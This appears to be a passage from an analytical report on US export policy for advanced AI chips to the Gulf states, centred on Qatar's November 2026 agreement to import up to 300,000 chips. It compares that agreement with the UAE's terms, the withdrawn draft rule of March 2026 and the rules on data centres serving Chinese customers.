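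Qatar is also very close to Iran, which Trump, speaking in Doha, called "a stone's throw away". In May 2025 the danger of an attack on Gulf data centres was mostly theoretical. After the war began in February 2026, Iran's earliest drone and missile attacks hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, according to Just Security. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. That month the ceasefire collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a video threatening the Abu Dhabi campus.

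The war therefore showed that Iran would attack data centres in the Gulf, but it is less clear whether they are still worth building. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's researchers modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital invested. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States. Satellite images nonetheless showed construction continuing at the Abu Dhabi campus.

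The figures are for the UAE, but delayed shipments and expensive insurance would affect Qatar in much the same way. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region, which gives Washington a strong reason to defend the country and Iran a reason to attack it.

### From the first licences to Pax Silica

Chip exports were slow to follow the tour. The US gave its first approvals for the UAE in October 2025, for American companies' projects there but not for G42. A US official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount. According to Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE*, the UAE had promised to match the value of the chips dollar for dollar.

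On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved G42 and Humain as well. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met what the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s equal about 132,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole UAE, but a third of the 400,000 that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that only a first batch had arrived by July 2026.

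On 12 January 2026, Qatar became the first Gulf state to sign Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure technology supply chains. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had already signed. The State Department said membership would let Qatar take part in joint projects in areas such as digital infrastructure, manufacturing and minerals.

The declaration did not exempt Qatar from export licences, and Qai still had to give Washington assurances like those of G42 and Humain if it wanted the best Nvidia chips. G42 and Humain had won their approvals before either of their countries joined, so signing was not a precondition for chips. Signing was more useful as a public signal that Qatar was on the American side.

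### The draft rule of March 2026

In March 2026 the administration considered turning its approach to the Gulf into a rule for everyone. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document that set different conditions for different quantities of chips:

| Quantity | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from licensing if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a larger cluster |
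| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The 300,000 chips that Qatar later negotiated would have exceeded the highest threshold. The Commerce Department said it wanted to formalise the approach of its "historic Middle East agreements", in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States.

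Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, thought the rule could help prevent diversion to China. But it would have required licences for exports to close allies too, and he suspected that the administration wanted the licences for bargaining rather than security. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. An official called the draft preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The withdrawal left BIS free to set such conditions case by case.

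### The UAE exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it moved the country out of group D:4, where Qatar remained, and into group A:5 with close American allies. Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for AI chips. The exceptions are:

- government agencies, but not state-owned companies
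- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can import. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that owns part of Anthropic.

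BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its system of export controls and its investment in the United States, which the bureau valued at "over $1 trillion". That figure is very hard to believe, because the White House had put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. BIS probably counted the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had pledged but mostly not yet invested.

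Just Security's researchers called the decision a remarkable victory for the UAE. They could not see what the United States had got in return, and found no new security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. The plan for G42 to become mostly American-owned would give Washington more oversight, but G42 received its exemption before the ownership change.

### Investment as a price for chips

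The United States made investment a condition of selling chips to the UAE. The May 2025 agreement tied Emirati data centres to American ones of equal size, and Just Security reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before the department authorised sales. The draft rule would have set a similar condition for the largest orders from any country, although a buyer could apparently have offered security guarantees instead.

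The amount of investment promised in return for the chips is much harder to determine. The dollar-for-dollar promise does not match the $1.4 trillion pledge, although Middle East Eye equates them. The pledge comes to $140 billion a year, or $280,000 for each of 500,000 chips a year, when an H100 cost about $25,000. Matching chip purchases would therefore account for only a small part of the pledge. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in May 2025 against trading chips for "illusory investment commitments". BIS's own use of the trillion-dollar figure suggests that a country could get credit for a pledge before the money arrived.

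Qatar's experience suggests that a pledge was not enough by itself to secure a chip deal. QIA promised $500 billion in the same month as the Emirati agreement, yet Qatar had no comparable chip deal by October 2026. The comparison has limits, because Qatar had apparently not asked for chips in 2025 and did not have Qai until the end of that year. Just Security expected other Gulf states to seek the UAE's new status. The agreement Qatar reached in November 2026 limited the number of chips.

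## The November 2026 agreement on 300,000 chips for Qatar

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Qatari Minister of State for Foreign Trade Ahmed bin Mohammed al-Sayed signed the agreement at the department's headquarters, according to Al-Arab's *قطر والولايات المتحدة توقعان اتفاقية ومذكرة تفاهم لتعزيز التعاون* (2026). The occasion was the eighth Qatar-US Strategic Dialogue, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Qatari prime minister chaired in Washington. The department calls the agreement a Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership; "super intelligence" is its current term for AI.

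### The terms

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) divides the chips between two kinds of user:

- up to 100,000 for Qai, Qatar's state-owned AI company
- up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

The security conditions cover physical access to the chips and remote access to their computing power. Operators must also check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce describes these requirements as "rigorous" and similar to those in its earlier deals in the region.

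Commerce summarised the agreement but did not publish the text. It did not say which models count as "advanced chips", how many can arrive each year or which American companies will use them. It also did not say how BIS will do its checks or what penalty Qai would face for breaking the rules.

Commerce's estimate of the exports' value is probably based on chips newer than the H100, and may include the servers around them. Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", but 300,000 H100s at about $25,000 each would cost only $7.5 billion. Even $20 billion, the lowest amount that phrase can mean, is about $67,000 a chip.

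Commerce has agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 chips to Qatar, but the agreement does not oblige Qai or anyone else to buy any. The number is therefore a ceiling, although Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) refers to the chips as an "order". Suppliers still need export licences from BIS before they can ship the chips, because Qatar remains in country group D:4.

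Licences can come months after an agreement. The UAE agreed its terms in May 2025, and BIS issued the first licences for Nvidia chips about five months later. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) put their value at several billion dollars and called them an initial step.

### Qai and Qatar's data centres

Middle East Eye reported that Qai is a subsidiary of QIA. Qai can draw on its $20 billion partnership with Brookfield. At $67,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $6.7 billion, about a third of that sum. Qai would also have to pay for buildings and power, and some of the $20 billion will go to other countries. But its owner is rich, so it could probably afford its full allowance of chips.

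Qai has started small. In October 2026 it announced that it was installing its first AI chips in a data centre belonging to MEEZA, a Qatari operator, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). MEEZA supplies the electricity and looks after the equipment, and Qai sells the computing power to businesses that want to keep their data in Qatar. The companies did not say how many chips they were installing. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said they had installed "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building limited the choice of chips.

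Qatar will need far more data centres to use all 300,000 chips. At Just Security's rate of 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, Qai's share would require about 290 megawatts and the full 300,000-chip ceiling about 860. Jonathan Atkin thought 500 megawatts by 2029 would be notable progress, but that would support only a little over half the ceiling, a year after the agreement's last year.

American companies could build some of the missing capacity. Al-Sayed has cited the cloud facilities they have already set up in Qatar as a strength, according to The Peninsula. But the companies would have to decide that more facilities were worth building so close to Iran. Qatar could easily end 2028 with far fewer than 300,000 chips even if BIS approves every application.

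### Comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Qatar at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If every chip under the new agreement were an H100, the total would be

300,000 × 15,830 ≈ 4.75 billion TPP,

which is six times the cap. Buyers are unlikely to want so many chips from 2022. By Harithas's calculation 13,192 GB300s would have used up the whole cap, so 300,000 of them would exceed it almost 23 times over.

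These multiples exaggerate the change, because the cap applied only to buyers that BIS had not approved for special treatment. Qai could have applied for the separate allowance for national companies, and American cloud companies had their own. The table compares the new limits, in H100-equivalents, with those older allowances.

| User | New limit | If all are H100s | If all are GB300s | Allowance under the 2025 rule |
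|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qai | 100,000 chips | 100,000 | about 378,000 | 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| American operators | 200,000 chips | 200,000 | about 757,000 | 7% of each company's worldwide total |

Qai would be far below its old allowance if its chips were H100s and 18% above it if they were GB300s. However, the new agreement runs a year longer, and BIS would presumably have set a further allowance for 2028. For the American share to fit within the old rule's 7% limit, the companies involved would need a combined total of about 10.8 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The largest cloud companies probably have that many between them already, although the rule also limited what they could place in middle-tier countries as a group.

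The 2026 terms allow at most slightly more chips than the best terms Qatar could have obtained under the old rule, but far more than the basic cap. They may also be easier to meet, since the old rule required approval from four departments and made American companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Commerce Department has mentioned no similar requirements for Qatar.

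The old cap measured computing power, but the new limits, at least in Commerce's summary, are numbers of chips, which gives Qatar a reason to wait for the most powerful model it can get. The full text may remove that incentive by counting in GB300-equivalents, as Commerce did in its 2025 limits for G42 and Humain. The new terms are tighter in one respect, because the American companies' 200,000 chips are a fixed number, whereas 7% of their computing power would have grown as they built more data centres elsewhere.

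### Comparison with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The 35,000 chips that the United States approved in 2025 for each of Saudi Arabia and the UAE were for two companies, Humain and G42, as Soliman makes clear. Each approval should therefore be compared with Qai's 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many, rather than with Qatar's 300,000, the comparison Dow Jones makes. American companies in the UAE had their own licences. Microsoft alone obtained permission in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips there, including GB300s, as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment, according to Fortune (2025).

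The UAE has since moved well ahead of Qatar in access to US chips. Under its July 2026 exemption, G42 and the main American companies there need no licences and face no limits, while Qatar still needs licences and has a ceiling on the number of chips.

Qatar's terms are closer to the draft that the UAE negotiated in May 2025, which also reserved most of the chips for American companies. Evertiq's *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year under that draft. Qai can import 100,000 over about two years.

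### Chinese customers and the rule of 16 November

A week before the signing, BIS filed a new rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

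Exporters already needed a licence to supply chips for such companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in guidance of 31 May. The new rule covers chips that a Chinese company rents rather than owns. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, it also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

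If a company in Dubai asked to rent several thousand of Qai's chips to train a model, Qai would have to find out who owns the company, directly or indirectly. If the ultimate parent were Chinese and the computing power "significant", the chips would need a licence for that use. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as requiring both chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, so Qai's suppliers would have to make checks too. The licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power, so it would appear to apply equally to an American company's data centre in Doha.

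It is therefore hard to tell how much protection the Qatar agreement adds. Its conditions on remote access and customer checks could ban Chinese customers altogether or mostly repeat what the new rule requires of everyone.

The rule and the agreement came at an awkward time for supporters of chip exports. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia had made $12 billion of deals with a company called Megaspeed for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense oversight by Congress. The "verifiable guardrails" that John Moolenaar demanded for the UAE in 2025 would be just as relevant to Qatar. Commerce says BIS will monitor compliance, but outsiders cannot judge that without the agreement's text.

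Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set a more precise threshold of about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years. Qai would stay just below the threshold if it bought 100,000 GB300s, but would probably cross it with Nvidia's next generation of chips. This threshold has become less meaningful as American data centres have grown. The Commerce Department argues that the agreement will increase American chip exports in the Gulf and secure America's lead in AI. That argument has some support, because two thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies will run.

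### The link to Qatar's investment pledges

Commerce connected the chips to Qatar's money in a single sentence, which said that the announcement "follows" the $1.2 trillion deal of May 2025 and that this deal included Qatari investment in the United States. "Follows" could mean that the May 2025 deal led to the chip agreement or only that it came first. Commerce named no amount that Qatar must invest to receive the chips and set no deadline for investing it.

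The Qatari commerce ministry came a little closer to linking technology access with investment. Its statement, carried by Al-Arab, listed mutual investment and easier access to advanced technology among the agreement's aims, and Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) gives the same two. But an aim is weaker than a condition, and mutual investment includes American investment in Qatar. American companies would presumably have to invest a good deal there to house 200,000 chips.

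Officials also discussed AI and investment together at the dialogue's economic session, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar, US stress importance of advancing economic partnership* (2026). The summary of the whole dialogue in Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026) mentions "more than $240bn in economic deals" from Trump's visit and promoting more Qatari investment through QIA. Those deals were almost entirely for aircraft, engineering and defence. The summary's economic passage omits both the $1.2 trillion and QIA's $500 billion pledge.

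The evidence for a trade is much stronger for the UAE, which received its first licences after making concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. BIS could apply the same policy to Qatar when it decides on individual licences. If it does, approvals should start soon after QIA makes specific commitments to American data centres.

The withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 would have treated Qatar's chips differently depending on how BIS counted them. A single order of 300,000 chips would have required investment in American AI data centres or security guarantees. Qai's 100,000 chips, counted separately, would have needed only assurances from the Qatari government, and the limit for a buyer on those terms was 100,000. Qai's allocation may match that limit by coincidence, but it is possible that officials kept to the draft's thresholds after withdrawing it.

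The order of events suggests that diplomacy and security counted for more than the pledge. Qatar made its pledge eighteen months before it got the agreement, and in between it set up Qai and joined Pax Silica. Al-Sayed signed a joint statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June, according to the Qatari Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs Participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that on 15 November, eight days before the chip agreement, Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners set out a common understanding of which AI technologies and infrastructure need protection. This does not rule out a private understanding about investment.

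The chips themselves may also count towards the $1.2 trillion, since the White House never defined the "economic exchange" that makes up the total. Al-Sayed put trade between the two countries at just over $7 billion in 2025. Chip exports of $20 billion over two years would more than double that but amount to less than 2% of the $1.2 trillion.
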